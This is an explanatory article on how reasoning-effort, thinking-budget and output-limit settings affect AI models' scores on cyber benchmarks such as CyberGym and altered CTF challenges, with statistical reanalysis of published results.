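# Reasoning-effort and thinking-budget settings in AI cyber benchmark results

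## What the effort settings control in a cyber test

Reasoning effort is a setting that influences how much an AI language model works on a problem before it answers or acts. It applies to reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long internal working first. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), this training uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful outputs, and the models learn through it to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Changing the setting on the same model changes the cost, the waiting time and sometimes the result, so a model's score on a test of hacking ability may depend partly on the setting used.

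Many hacking tests consist of capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. Each is a security puzzle in which the solver exploits a weakness, such as a badly chosen encryption key or a website that doesn't check what visitors type into it, to find a secret string called the flag. The format comes from contests between human hackers. It suits automatic testing because a program can compare the submitted string with the right one.

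A cyber benchmark is a fixed collection of such tasks with rules for running and scoring them. Instead of flags, some benchmarks require another result that software can check, such as an input that crashes a vulnerable program. Results are usually summarised as a solve rate, which can mean either the share of challenges solved or the share of attempts that succeed. These figures can differ widely. If a model gets five attempts at each of ten challenges and succeeds exactly once on four of them, it has solved 40 per cent of the challenges, but only 8 per cent of its attempts have succeeded.

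### One attempt, step by step

A language model only produces text. To attack a challenge it needs a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, feeds back their output and decides when an attempt ends. The model reasons about the problem and issues a command. The scaffold runs the command on an isolated computer and returns the output, and the model reads it and reasons again. Each pass through this loop is a turn, and the model and scaffold together are an agent. The loop stops when the agent submits the right flag, when it gives up, or when it hits a run cap, a limit on the whole attempt in total tokens, dollars, turns or time. (A token is a word or a piece of one, the unit in which models read and write.)

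In an invented example, the challenge folder holds an encrypted file and the short program that encrypted it. On its first turn, the model writes 200 tokens of reasoning and a command that lists the folder. On the second, it prints the program. The program built its key from the time of day in seconds, so there are only 86,400 possible keys. On the third turn, the model uses 3,000 tokens of reasoning to work this out, then writes a script to try them all. The script finds nothing. On the fourth turn, the model uses another 1,000 tokens to work out that the script was looking for text in the wrong encoding, then corrects it and runs it again. The output now contains a string that begins with `flag{`, which the model submits on the fifth turn.

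Reasoning tokens are the text a model generates to work on a problem. Providers usually bill for them and often hide them. OpenAI says a single response can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them, depending on the problem.

An effort level is a named setting, such as `low` or `high`, that controls how much a model reasons without fixing an exact amount. It applies to all five turns in the example. At a low level, the model might have skipped the long reasoning on turn three and tried a handful of common passwords. At a high level, it might have tested the script on a sample file before using it and found the encoding mistake a turn earlier.

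A thinking budget is a number of reasoning tokens that the user sets as a cap or target. A budget of 2,000 tokens per response would not have affected turns one and four. On turn three, the model would have had a target of about 2,000 tokens instead of using 3,000, and it might have stopped before working out how the program made its key.

The run cap is set outside the model and doesn't change how the model works unless the scaffold shows the model the cap. If the scaffold had stopped the attempt after four turns, the benchmark would have scored it as a failure even though the flag was already on the screen.

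The thinking budget is easily confused with the limit on the length of one response, which OpenAI and Google call `max_output_tokens` and Anthropic calls `max_tokens`. The provider enforces this limit on reasoning and visible text combined. If the model reaches it while still reasoning, OpenAI returns a response marked incomplete, possibly with no visible text. In a cyber test, the agent would then use up a turn without issuing a command. OpenAI therefore advises new users to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. A tester who raises the effort level but keeps a small output limit may see the score fall simply because responses are cut off.

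Higher effort also reduces the number of turns an agent gets when a run is capped by tokens, but not when it is capped by turns. Suppose each command and its output take 1,000 tokens. A model that adds 500 reasoning tokens per turn uses 1,500 tokens a turn, and one that adds 5,000 uses 6,000. Under a cap of 60,000 new tokens, the first model gets 40 turns and the second gets 10. Under a cap of 30 turns, both get 30, but the first uses 45,000 tokens and the second uses 180,000.

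### The controls at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each moved towards named effort levels for some of their models, though their scales differ. OpenAI describes its levels in a guide to reasoning models, and its older defaults appear in Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, an undated programmer's reference entry. Anthropic's *Effort* describes the rules for Claude models, and its *Extended thinking* covers the older token budgets. Google runs two services for its Gemini models, with separate instructions in Google's *Gemini thinking* and Google Cloud's *Thinking*.

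| Models | Control | Permitted values | Default | What the value is | Documented by, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o-series, GPT-5 | Effort level | `low`, `medium`, `high`; GPT-5 also `minimal` | `medium` | Instruction | Microsoft, undated |
| GPT-5.1 | Effort level | `none`, `low`, `medium`, `high` | `none` | Instruction | Microsoft, undated |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol | Effort level | A subset of `none`, `minimal`, `low`, `medium`, `high`, `xhigh`, `max`, by model | `medium` | Instruction | OpenAI, 22 November 2026 |
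| Claude 4.5 models and earlier Claude 4 models; deprecated on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Thinking budget | 1,024 tokens or more, normally below the output limit | No preset; the user supplies a number | Target | Anthropic, 14 November 2026 |
| Most Claude models from Opus 4.5 on | Effort level | `low`, `medium`, `high`; newer models add `max` and `xhigh` | `high` | Instruction | Anthropic, 23 November 2026 |
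| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Effort level | `low`, `medium`, `high`, `xhigh`, `max` | `medium` | Instruction | Anthropic, 23 November 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Thinking budget | 128 to 32,768 tokens | Automatic, up to 8,192 | Soft limit | Google Cloud, 22 August 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Thinking budget | 1 to 24,576 tokens, or 0 for off | Automatic, up to 8,192 | Soft limit | Google Cloud, 22 August 2026 |
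| Gemini 3.1 Pro preview | Thinking level | `low`, `medium`, `high` | `high` | Instruction | Google, 14 October 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 4 Argon | Thinking level | `low`, `medium`, `high` | `medium` | Instruction | Google, 14 October 2026 |

Google uses "thinking level" for what the other two call effort. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models also have a `pro` mode, in which the model does more work for each answer at greater cost. This mode is independent of the effort level, so "GPT-5.6 at medium" can mean medium effort with `pro` mode on or off.

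None of the controls in the table is a hard cap on reasoning. Token budgets come closest, but they are approximate. Anthropic calls its budget a target and warns that Claude may stop reasoning well before reaching it, though in August 2025 it still described the same number as the maximum Claude was allowed to use. Google Cloud says its budget is a soft limit and the actual total can vary. If a benchmark reports a budget of 16,000 tokens, that is the amount requested, and only the token counts that the provider returns with each response show how much reasoning took place.

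The named levels set the amount of reasoning even less precisely. OpenAI says that the effort level "guides" the model, which also adjusts its reasoning to the difficulty of the task at every level. Anthropic calls effort a behavioural signal and says that at a low level Claude still thinks about sufficiently difficult problems, but less than it would at a higher level. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*, which announced thinking levels, describes them as relative guidelines without a strict token guarantee.

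Anthropic's newer models also use what the company calls adaptive thinking. Claude reasoned on every request under the old token budget, but with adaptive thinking the model determines for each request whether to reason and for how long, and the effort level influences the result. Claude models numbered 4.7 or higher reject token budgets, so a tester repeating an older budgeted run on one of them has no exactly equivalent setting. Anthropic's sample conversion replaces a 10,000-token budget on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with effort `high`, and the company tells users to expect different behaviour afterwards.

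A single company's documentation can be inconsistent. Google Cloud states that setting a thinking level for a Gemini 2.5 model produces an error, while Google lists `low`, `medium` and `high` as valid for the same models on its other service. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, thinking is off by default in one set of instructions and automatic, up to 8,192 tokens, in the other. Anyone who tests that model at its default setting would have to say which service they used.

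### Why "high" means different things

The effort setting `high` means different things on different models. No provider defines it as a number of tokens, and the scales differ in length. `high` is the top setting on Gemini 4 Argon, but the third of five on Claude Opus 5.5, below `xhigh` and `max`. Comparing the two models at `high` would therefore test Gemini at its top setting and Claude two settings below its top.

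The same effort level can also mean different things within one family of models. Anthropic says that it calibrated the levels of Claude Sonnet 5.5 differently from those of Claude Sonnet 5, so the same level produces a different amount of thinking. It describes Claude Sonnet 5 at `medium` as comparable to Claude Sonnet 4.6 at `high`. It also says that Claude Fable 5 at lower effort settings often outperforms earlier models at `xhigh`. Anthropic advises customers who change models to test the levels again on their own tasks rather than carry over an old setting.

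Matching the models by default setting is no better, because a default is a commercial compromise between quality, speed and price. Companies tend to recommend higher settings for security work. OpenAI lists security and code review among the common uses of `xhigh`, two steps above the `medium` default of most of its recent models, but advises customers to use `xhigh` only where their own tests show a clear benefit. Google gives scanning code for vulnerabilities as an example of a job for `high`. A cyber benchmark run at the default may therefore test a model at a lower setting than its developer suggests for such work. The providers' manuals contain no cyber results that show whether the higher setting would raise scores by much.

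Software between the tester and the model can also change or ignore the setting. Docker, which makes tools for running software in isolated environments, documents one tool with a single `thinking_budget` field for many providers' models. With OpenAI's models, an unsupported value makes the request fail. Other providers' models get a translated value or none, and the tool currently ignores the field for xAI and Mistral. A configuration file for an xAI or Mistral model could therefore contain `high` while the model ran at its default.

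### Effort in an agent is more than thinking time

In a single question-and-answer exchange, more effort mostly means a longer wait for the answer, but in an agent it can also change how the model uses its tools. Anthropic's effort setting applies to every token Claude produces, including its tool calls. At lower levels, Claude tends to make fewer tool calls, combine several operations into one call and act without a preamble. At higher levels, it may make more calls and explain its plan first. A token budget applies only to the reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 accepts both controls, and Anthropic tells users of that model to set effort for the response as a whole and the budget for the depth of thinking.

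Effort can also change when the agent stops. Anthropic warns that in long agent tasks Claude Haiku 5.5 at `low` is more likely to skip a search, skip a check or stop early, any of which could make it miss a flag. In the invented challenge above, the first script found nothing, and an agent inclined to stop early could have concluded that the time-of-day theory was wrong. But extra checks use turns and tokens, and under a tight run cap an agent could fail because it checked too much. A higher effort level therefore won't necessarily raise the score. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) measured such changes in behaviour in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, using coding and terminal tasks, which resemble CTF work in that an agent types commands and reads the results.

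When a model can reason matters as much to an agent as how much it can reason, because CTF work depends on reacting to the output of each command. Recent Claude models can reason between tool calls without special configuration. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and earlier Claude 4 models with a token budget need an extra line in the request to do this, and Claude Haiku 4.5 can't do it. Two testers could therefore give Claude Opus 4.5 the same budget and get different agents, one that thinks about each tool result and one that thinks only before its first tool call.

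### Uncontrolled variables and the effort sweep

When a benchmark author publishes a solve rate with only the model's name, the effort level is an uncontrolled variable, meaning a setting that can change the score but that the tester neither holds fixed nor reports. Suppose model A scores 45 per cent at `max` and model B scores 38 per cent at its default. The seven-point gap reflects both the difference between the models and the difference between the settings, in unknown proportions. If the author reported both settings, the comparison would still be uneven, but readers could allow for that. Reporting the setting as "default" is a partial fix at best, because defaults vary. GPT-5.1 defaults to `none`, which means no reasoning, while most OpenAI models around it default to `medium`. "Default" is therefore informative only with a model version and a date.

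To find out how much the setting matters, researchers run an effort sweep, testing the same model on the same tasks at several effort levels with everything else held fixed. Sun and colleagues varied effort within each pairing of model and benchmark and kept the tasks, prompts and scaffold the same. They used each provider's effort control and left the parameters that control randomness in the model's output at their defaults.

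In a cyber test, the things to hold fixed include the exact model version, the scaffold, its tools, the agent's network access and the wording of the prompt. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains how to make Claude think more or less through plain instructions, such as a request to think hard before responding. A sentence like that in the scaffold's prompt pushes the model towards more reasoning at every effort level and might narrow the gap between levels.

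Testers also need to hold constant how much of its earlier reasoning a model keeps. By default, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models carry available reasoning from earlier parts of a conversation into later ones, while the company's previous models don't. Whether reasoning carries over also depends on whether the scaffold passes it back to the model. Some recent Claude models allow the effort setting to change mid-conversation, and if a scaffold uses this feature, no single effort label describes the whole run.

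The output limit should be the same at every effort level and high enough that it rarely cuts the model off, which takes some care at the highest levels. For Claude Opus 5 at `xhigh` or `max`, Anthropic suggests starting with a limit of 64,000 tokens. Google caps an ordinary request to Gemini 4 Argon at 65,536 tokens, including reasoning, and requires a separate background mode for anything longer.

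Holding the run cap fixed is harder, because a fixed token cap gives high-effort runs fewer turns and a fixed turn cap gives them more tokens, so neither is neutral. A fixed token or dollar cap suits measuring what an attacker could do on a given budget, while a generous turn cap suits measuring what the model can do at all. Researchers can at least report the cap's unit and the share of attempts it ended at each effort level. If the cap ended 5 per cent of attempts at `low` and 40 per cent at `high`, the sweep measured the effect of the cap as well as the effect of effort.

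Finally, the sweep needs enough attempts, because a model can solve a challenge on one try and fail it on the next at the same setting. If a model solves each of 50 challenges half the time at both of two effort levels, and the tester runs every challenge once per level, the two solve rates will differ by 10 percentage points or more by chance in about 37 per cent of sweeps. Results on real benchmarks usually vary less, since a model solves some challenges nearly every time and others almost never. Even so, a gap of a few points on a small set of challenges is weak evidence that effort made a difference.

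## A large gain: GPT-5 at minimal and high effort on CyberGym

In *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5 on 300 tasks from their benchmark of the same name. The model solved 7.7 per cent of the tasks at `minimal` effort and 22.0 per cent at `high`. A gap of 14 points on that many tasks is much harder to put down to chance. The other three models in the comparison gained three points or less from thinking.

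### What a CyberGym task involves

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built CyberGym from 1,507 known vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library OpenSSL. The bugs come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds random data to open-source programs and records the inputs that break them. Most are memory errors in C or C++ code, where a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't.

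In level 1, the standard version of a task, the agent gets a description of one vulnerability and the program's unpatched source code. The median description is 24 words long, and the median codebase has 1,117 files and about 387,000 lines. The agent has to write a proof of concept, an input file that triggers the bug. It can test candidate files on the unpatched program, and after each test it sees the program's output and whether the program crashed.

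To score the result, the benchmark runs the file on two builds of the program, one from before the fix and one from after it. Both builds contain sanitizers, which are checks that crash a program when it misuses memory. The file must crash the old build but not the patched one.

Wang and colleagues show one successful attempt, in which an agent running GPT-4.1 attacked the image library GraphicsMagick. According to the description, a function that reads MNG images didn't check whether a certain block of data was at least five bytes long. The agent searched the code for the function, looked at a sample image and built a file with an empty block, which had no effect because the code skips empty blocks. It then tried a one-byte block, and the program read past the end of the block and crashed. The agent had already printed the line that skips empty blocks before its first try, so a model that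 reasoned longer might have saved a turn.

A CTF challenge usually involves a small program with a planted weakness and an intended solution, and finding the flag is an unmistakable sign of success. In CyberGym, the agent has to search a large program, written for other purposes, for a bug that nobody planted. It also gets a weaker sign of success. At level 1 it can't run the patched build and is instructed to stop as soon as the old build crashes, so it may stop after triggering the wrong bug.

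The scoring rule doesn't always catch this, because the patched build sometimes contains fixes for other bugs too. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) examined 1,286 successes from one run of a later model, GLM-5.3. Relying partly on another language model's judgement, they classed 89 as hits on a different bug and left 10 more undecided for lack of evidence. Removing those 99 lowered GLM-5.3's score from 85.3 to 78.8 per cent. An error of this size wouldn't explain GPT-5's gain. Even if the same share of its high-effort successes were doubtful and none of its minimal-effort ones were, the gap would shrink only from 14.3 points to about 12.6.

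### The thinking-mode comparison

Wang and colleagues compared the two modes on 300 tasks drawn at random from the 1,507. They used a subset partly because a full run costs about $3,000 even with thinking off. All four models worked in OpenHands, a general-purpose scaffold for coding agents, with a cap of 100 turns per task in both modes.

| Model | Lower setting | Higher setting | Solve rate, lower | Solve rate, higher | Gain in points | Standard error of the gain |
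|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Thinking off | Thinking on | 2.7% | 4.7% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Thinking off | Budget of 2,048 tokens | 14.3% | 17.3% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Thinking off | Budget of 2,048 tokens | 17.7% | 19.3% | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5 | `minimal` | `high` | 7.7% | 22.0% | 14.3 | 2.8 |

The solve rates are the published figures, and the last two columns are calculated from them. The standard error is how far a measured rate typically lies from the rate the same model would get on an unlimited number of similar tasks. For a solve rate *p* on *n* tasks, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). GPT-5 solved 23 of the 300 tasks at `minimal`, which gives √(0.077 × 0.923/300), or 1.5 points. It solved 66 at `high`, which gives 2.4 points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squares of these two standard errors, about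 2.8 points.

GPT-5's gain is therefore about five standard errors, far more than luck would plausibly produce. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 9 to 20 points, so the gain is large but its exact size is uncertain. This calculation treats the two runs as independent, but both used the same tasks, so the true uncertainty is probably a little smaller. Running all 1,507 tasks at both settings would have cut the standard errors of the two rates to about 0.7 and 1.1 points.

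The same researchers also gave GPT-4.1 the crash report, the patch and the patched code for each bug, in addition to the description. Its solve rate on the full benchmark rose from 9.4 to 17.1 per cent. GPT-5 gained more than that from a change of effort level alone.

The other three gains are too small to distinguish from chance. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 58 tasks with thinking on and 53 with it off. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored three points higher with thinking on, but its score with thinking off also varied by 2.4 points, from 14.3 per cent on the 300-task subset to 11.9 per cent on the full benchmark. Still, all three models scored higher with thinking on, which is mild evidence that it helped them a little.

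The researchers' conclusion depended on which models they tested. In the first version of the paper, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared the two modes only on Qwen3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and reported that thinking improved performance slightly. That version didn't include GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4, and the best score it reported was 11.9 per cent. The researchers also counted there how often agents crashed the patched build, which can reveal a bug the developers missed. Thinking lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on that measure by two points.

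### Why GPT-5 gained more

Wang and colleagues say little about what caused the jump. They note that it is consistent with GPT-5's results on other benchmarks and cite OpenAI's launch announcement. This consistency makes a fluke less likely, but it doesn't explain why the Claude models didn't show a similar jump.

Part of the answer may be that the models didn't get comparable amounts of thinking. GPT-5 ran at `high`, its top setting. The two Claude models had a thinking budget of 2,048 tokens per response, only twice the minimum that Anthropic accepts. In the previous section's invented challenge, a single hard turn took 3,000 reasoning tokens. So we can't tell from this experiment whether Claude Sonnet 4 benefits less from reasoning than GPT-5 does or had less room for it. Running Claude Sonnet 4 with a larger budget, such as 16,000 tokens, would help to separate the two explanations.

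In Wang and colleagues' setup, the Claude models reasoned only in response to a user's message, so an agent that used tools would have done all its thinking before the first tool call. To avoid this, the researchers switched off Claude's tool use in both halves of the comparison. Presumably OpenHands then read commands from the model's ordinary text and sent the results back as user messages. This makes the comparison within each Claude model fairer, but the results may not represent how either model performs in its normal configuration.

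GPT-5's gain may also be larger because `minimal` removes most of the reasoning that OpenAI trained it to do, while the Claude models already did fairly well with thinking off. A model without a separate thinking phase can still reason in its visible text, and OpenHands has a tool that prompts the model to write down its progress and plan its next steps. If the Claude models reasoned more in their visible text than GPT-5 did at `minimal`, they had less to gain from thinking, though the published scores can't show whether they did.

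More reasoning doesn't guarantee a good score either. OpenAI's o4-mini, which can't run with reasoning off, solved only 2.5 per cent of the full benchmark at medium effort, well below GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning phase. Wang and colleagues found that o4-mini often ended the attempt early after asking the user for confirmation, even though no user was there to reply.

### How the setting changes the ranking

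On the 300 tasks, GPT-5 at `minimal` ranks third of the four models, ten points behind Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking off. At `high` it ranks first, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 in either mode. Which of the two models appears better at the task therefore depends on which GPT-5 score is reported.

The evidence that GPT-5 trails Claude Sonnet 4 at `minimal` effort is much stronger than the evidence that it leads at `high`. At `minimal`, GPT-5 scored 7.8 per cent on all 1,507 tasks against Claude Sonnet 4's 17.9, a gap of about eight standard errors. At `high`, GPT-5 solved 66 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking on solved 58, a difference of 2.7 points with a standard error of 3.3. Even against Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking off, GPT-5's lead of 4.3 points is only about 1.3 standard errors. The safest reading is that higher effort took GPT-5 from clearly behind Claude Sonnet 4 to roughly level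 with it, and perhaps ahead.

The paper's main chart ranks eleven models on the full benchmark and puts GPT-5 fourth, just below GPT-4.1. Wang and colleagues label the entry "GPT-5 (minimal)", which explains its low rank to a careful reader. But the chart mixes settings, with thinking off for most models, `minimal` for GPT-5 and medium for o4-mini. If someone copied the number without its label, GPT-5 would look like a step backwards from GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released four months earlier.

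Such a mistake could matter in a search for unknown bugs. The researchers had GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 look for vulnerabilities in the latest versions of 431 projects, with no description to guide them, and chose `high` for GPT-5 because it had scored best on the benchmark. GPT-5 found 22 bugs that the researchers confirmed as previously unknown, and GPT-4.1 found 7. The researchers didn't repeat the search at `minimal`, so it's unclear how much of that difference is due to effort. But a reader who judged the two models by the main chart would have expected GPT-4.1 to do at least as well.

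### Limits of the result

`minimal` is GPT-5's lowest reasoning setting, and few people would choose it for security work. The experiment didn't test `low` or the default, `medium`, so its results don't show where the gain occurs. If most of it comes between `minimal` and `low`, testing at the default lowers scores only slightly, and the setting matters mainly when someone turns reasoning almost off to save money. If the gain builds evenly up to `high`, scores at the default also considerably understate what the model can do.

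GPT-5's output limit at `high` is also unclear. Wang and colleagues normally limited OpenHands to 2,048 output tokens per response, and raised the limit to 4,096 for Qwen3 and Claude with thinking on. They say that thinking runs had a higher limit, but they don't list the one for GPT-5 at `high`. If it was also 4,096, far below the 25,000 that OpenAI recommends, some responses were probably cut off, and 22.0 per cent would be an underestimate.

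Runs were capped by number of turns, not tokens or dollars, so the model could reason more at high effort without using up turns. A cap on spending could have narrowed the 14-point gap.

Each score comes from a single run, but the standard errors above already include the chance variation from trying each task only once. They don't include faults that affect a whole run, such as a provider outage or a badly configured scaffold. A second run would have been an inexpensive way to check for such faults.

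GPT-5 might also have remembered some of the bugs from its training data, since all of them are public. At `minimal`, it solved 7.7 per cent (108 of 1,394) of the tasks whose bugs became public before its knowledge cutoff and 8.0 per cent (9 of 113) of those whose bugs became public later. These rates show no sign of memorisation, although 113 tasks are too few to rule out a modest effect. Wang and colleagues report this check only for `minimal`, so longer reasoning might still help the model recall a known bug.

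All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and CyberGym scores have risen sharply since. GLM-5.3 reached 85.3 per cent in the run that Ding and Wu examined, and TrendAI (2026), a unit of the security company Trend Micro, announced 97 per cent in August 2026 for a system that combines seven models. Another gain of 14 points is impossible from 97 per cent. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, from the company depthfirst, argues that even the difference between 90 and 95 per cent may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than better security skills. A new effort sweep on CyberGym with a leading model could easily find almost no change because the model already solves nearly everything at its lower settings.

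## Little change: high and default reasoning on families of altered CTF challenges

Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, ran four models on CTF challenges at their default settings and again with reasoning set to high. They concluded that explicit reasoning "has little effect on success rates", whereas GPT-5 almost tripled its solve rate on CyberGym between `minimal` and `high`. These results conflict less than they seem to. One of the four models probably already had high reasoning as its default, another showed a fairly clear gain, and most of the challenges were so easy or so hard that extra reasoning had little chance to change the outcome.

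### Turning one challenge into 24

The researchers, most of them at Imperial College London and one also at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), wanted to know whether a model that solves a public CTF challenge can reason about the code or relies on familiar names and patterns. They built Evolve-CTF, a tool that rewrites a challenge's Python source code without changing what the program does. Every version keeps the original weakness, so the same attack works on all of them.

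One of the challenges is Dynastic, from the Cybench benchmark. Its program encrypts a message by moving each letter along the alphabet according to the letter's position in the message. The first letter stays put, the second moves one place, the third moves two, and so on. The solver gets the program and the encrypted message, and recovers the flag by moving the letters back. When Evolve-CTF renames everything in the program, the function `to_identity_map` becomes `filter_l` and the variable `c` becomes `header_t`, but the encryption stays the same.

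The tool can also insert four kinds of junk, either separately or all together in smaller amounts: loops that never run, redundant conditions, redundant functions and misleading comments. It can then pass the code through PyObfuscator, a separate program that renames everything, encrypts the text strings and compresses the result, so a model that opens the file sees mostly unreadable bytes. Combinations of these steps produce 23 altered versions of each challenge, or 24 with the original.

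Honarvar and colleagues did this for 16 challenges, two from Cybench and 14 from an older benchmark, InterCode. They tested nine models, four of them at two reasoning settings, for 13 configurations in all. Each configuration attempted every version five times, giving 24,960 runs. The agents worked in Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation framework, with tools to run shell commands, run Python scripts and submit a flag. Each run allowed three guesses at the flag and up to 200,000 tokens.

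### What the scores measure

| Model | Score at default (90% interval) | Score at high (90% interval) | Change in points | Rank of 13, default → high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.4% (58.5–62.2) | 56.1% (54.4–57.8) | −4.3 | 1 → 2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.4% (44.5–48.3) | 52.4% (50.7–54.0) | +6.0 | 12 → 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 48.4% (46.8–50.1) | 48.8% (47.3–50.4) | +0.4 | 9 → 8 |
| Qwen 3 Max | 48.9% (47.2–50.5) | 47.6% (45.9–49.3) | −1.3 | 7 → 10 |

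These percentages measure how each configuration compared with the other 12 on the 384 challenge versions, not how often it solved them. For each version, Honarvar and colleagues averaged a configuration's five runs and compared that average with each of the others. A higher average earned 1, an equal one 0.5 and a lower one 0, and the percentage is the mean of all these results. For example, if a configuration solves a version in three runs out of five, and two of the others do worse, six do equally well and four do better, it scores (2 + 6 × 0.5)/12, or 42 per cent, on that version. Its solve rate there is 60 per cent.

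The method counts wins but ignores their margin, so five successes against four earns the same point as five against none. A version that every configuration always solves, or that none ever solves, gives them all 50 per cent and brings their scores closer together. GPT-5.1's rise of six points means roughly that one comparison in eight moved up a step, from a loss to a tie or from a tie to a win. That rise can't be converted into a gain in solve rate and compared with GPT-5's 14 points on CyberGym.

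Still, GPT-5.1's two intervals don't overlap, and it climbed from twelfth place to fourth. Honarvar and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning somewhat helped this model. Their charts show a substantial gain on one InterCode challenge and typically little or no difference on the others. In that challenge, the agent runs a script and must give the resulting number in binary. Each challenge and its versions make up a sixteenth of the score. If a model went from losing every comparison on one challenge to tying them all, its score would rise by about three points, so this challenge alone could account for much of GPT-5.1's gain.

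The changes for Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Max are well within the margin of error. Gemini 3 Pro's drop is less likely to be noise, since its intervals don't overlap either.

### What "default" meant for each model

Honarvar and colleagues describe the default settings as minimal reasoning, without listing them for each model. That description appears to be wrong for Gemini 3 Pro. According to a November 2025 version of Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*, the model defaults to `high` when the user doesn't set a thinking level. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro* lists only `low` and `high`, so the default was already the highest setting. Elsewhere in their paper, Honarvar and colleagues describe the lower setting as one where reasoning "is not explicitly set to high". If they left the setting blank, Gemini 3 Pro ran at `high` in both conditions.

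In that case the 4.3-point drop has nothing to do with the amount of reasoning requested. Chance doesn't explain the drop well either, because the gap is about 2.8 standard errors, judging by the published intervals. Google's service might have changed between the two sets of runs, or Inspect might have passed the setting to the model in an unexpected way. This pair therefore can't support any conclusion about the effect of reasoning. The drop also makes GPT-5.1's six-point difference a little less convincing, since a similar disturbance could have contributed to it.

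GPT-5.1, by contrast, defaults to `none`. This is stricter than GPT-5's `minimal`, which still allowed some reasoning tokens, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.1*. The default has been `none` since the model's release to developers on 13 November 2025, when Willison (2025) noted it in *Introducing GPT-5.1 for developers*. So the only pair with a clear gain compared no reasoning with the model's top setting. This fits the CyberGym result better than the paper's headline conclusion does, since GPT-5 also started from almost no reasoning there.

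OpenAI adds that GPT-5 at `minimal` sometimes ended tasks too early in its own tests, which might explain some of the model's poor results at that setting on CyberGym. Early stopping can't have had much effect in the study of altered challenges, because nearly all the failed runs there continued until they reached the token cap.

The paper doesn't define the default setting for Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Max, so it may differ greatly from the high setting or hardly at all. Each model's almost identical scores at the two settings are therefore only weak evidence that reasoning makes no difference.

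The other five models ran only at their defaults. Honarvar and colleagues reported that Grok 4, Magistral Medium and MiniMax M2.1 had no reasoning control. They left out a high-reasoning variant of Claude Opus 4.5 because of the cost and because they understood Claude's control to be a token budget, with no level that Anthropic defined as high. Claude Opus 4.5's `high` effort level is its default, so a run labelled "high" might have repeated the Gemini problem. A large thinking budget would have been a better test, even without an official figure for "high".

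The researchers ran DeepSeek V3.2 at high reasoning but discarded the results because of a bug in its tool calling. They cite a report in which the model failed to call tools when it could reason between calls. An agent that can't issue commands will fail however well it reasons, so keeping these runs would have made high reasoning look harmful when the fault was in the software.

### Most versions were too easy or too hard

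Honarvar and colleagues chose challenges that models could already solve, since they would learn nothing from making an unsolvable challenge harder. They tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on the Python challenges in Cybench and InterCode. The models reliably solved two of the 18 Cybench challenges and almost never solved the rest within 200,000 tokens. They solved 19 of the 20 InterCode challenges, but the researchers dropped five of those 19 for technical reasons.

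This choice suits a study of robustness but isn't ideal for measuring the effect of reasoning. Some of the InterCode challenges require very little thought. In one, the agent replaces a call to `exec`, which runs code, with a call to `print`, which displays it. In another, it disables the line that makes the program quit. Since OpenAI's models reason less on easy tasks at any reasoning level, GPT-5.1's two settings may differ less here than you would expect from their labels.

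The solve rates for each kind of alteration left little room for improvement. Each figure in the table pools 1,040 attempts across all 13 configurations, with a 90 per cent interval in brackets.

| Alteration | Solve rate without PyObfuscator | Solve rate with PyObfuscator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% (96.7–99.3) | 28.4% (22.8–33.9) |
| Comments | 97.0% (95.1–98.9) | 28.8% (23.3–34.4) |
| Conditions | 95.1% (93.0–97.2) | 22.9% (17.5–28.3) |
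| Functions | 94.3% (91.9–96.8) | 24.4% (18.9–29.9) |
| Loops | 88.5% (85.4–91.5) | 24.6% (19.2–30.1) |
| All four | 64.0% (58.9–69.2) | 24.7% (19.3–30.2) |
| Renaming | 97.3% (95.8–98.9) | 27.1% (21.7–32.6) |
| Renaming and comments | 96.1% (94.1–98.1) | 27.4% (21.9–32.9) |
| Renaming and conditions | 91.0% (88.0–93.9) | 24.5% (19.0–30.0) |
| Renaming and functions | 89.4% (86.2–92.7) | 23.6% (18.1–29.0) |
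| Renaming and loops | 81.2% (76.9–85.4) | 25.1% (19.5–30.6) |
| Renaming and all four | 55.7% (50.3–61.1) | 24.2% (18.7–29.8) |

Without PyObfuscator, agents solved ten of the 12 kinds of version more than 80 per cent of the time. With it, solve rates fell below 30 per cent, and even that overstates how well agents handled the obfuscation. In three of the 16 challenges, the agent only has to run the supplied program, perhaps with some input, to get the flag. Obfuscated code still runs, so nearly every configuration solved these three in every version. If they were solved every time, they would contribute 18.75 percentage points to each solve rate. The average with PyObfuscator is 25.5 per cent, so the solve rate on the other 13 challenges would be only about 8 per cent.

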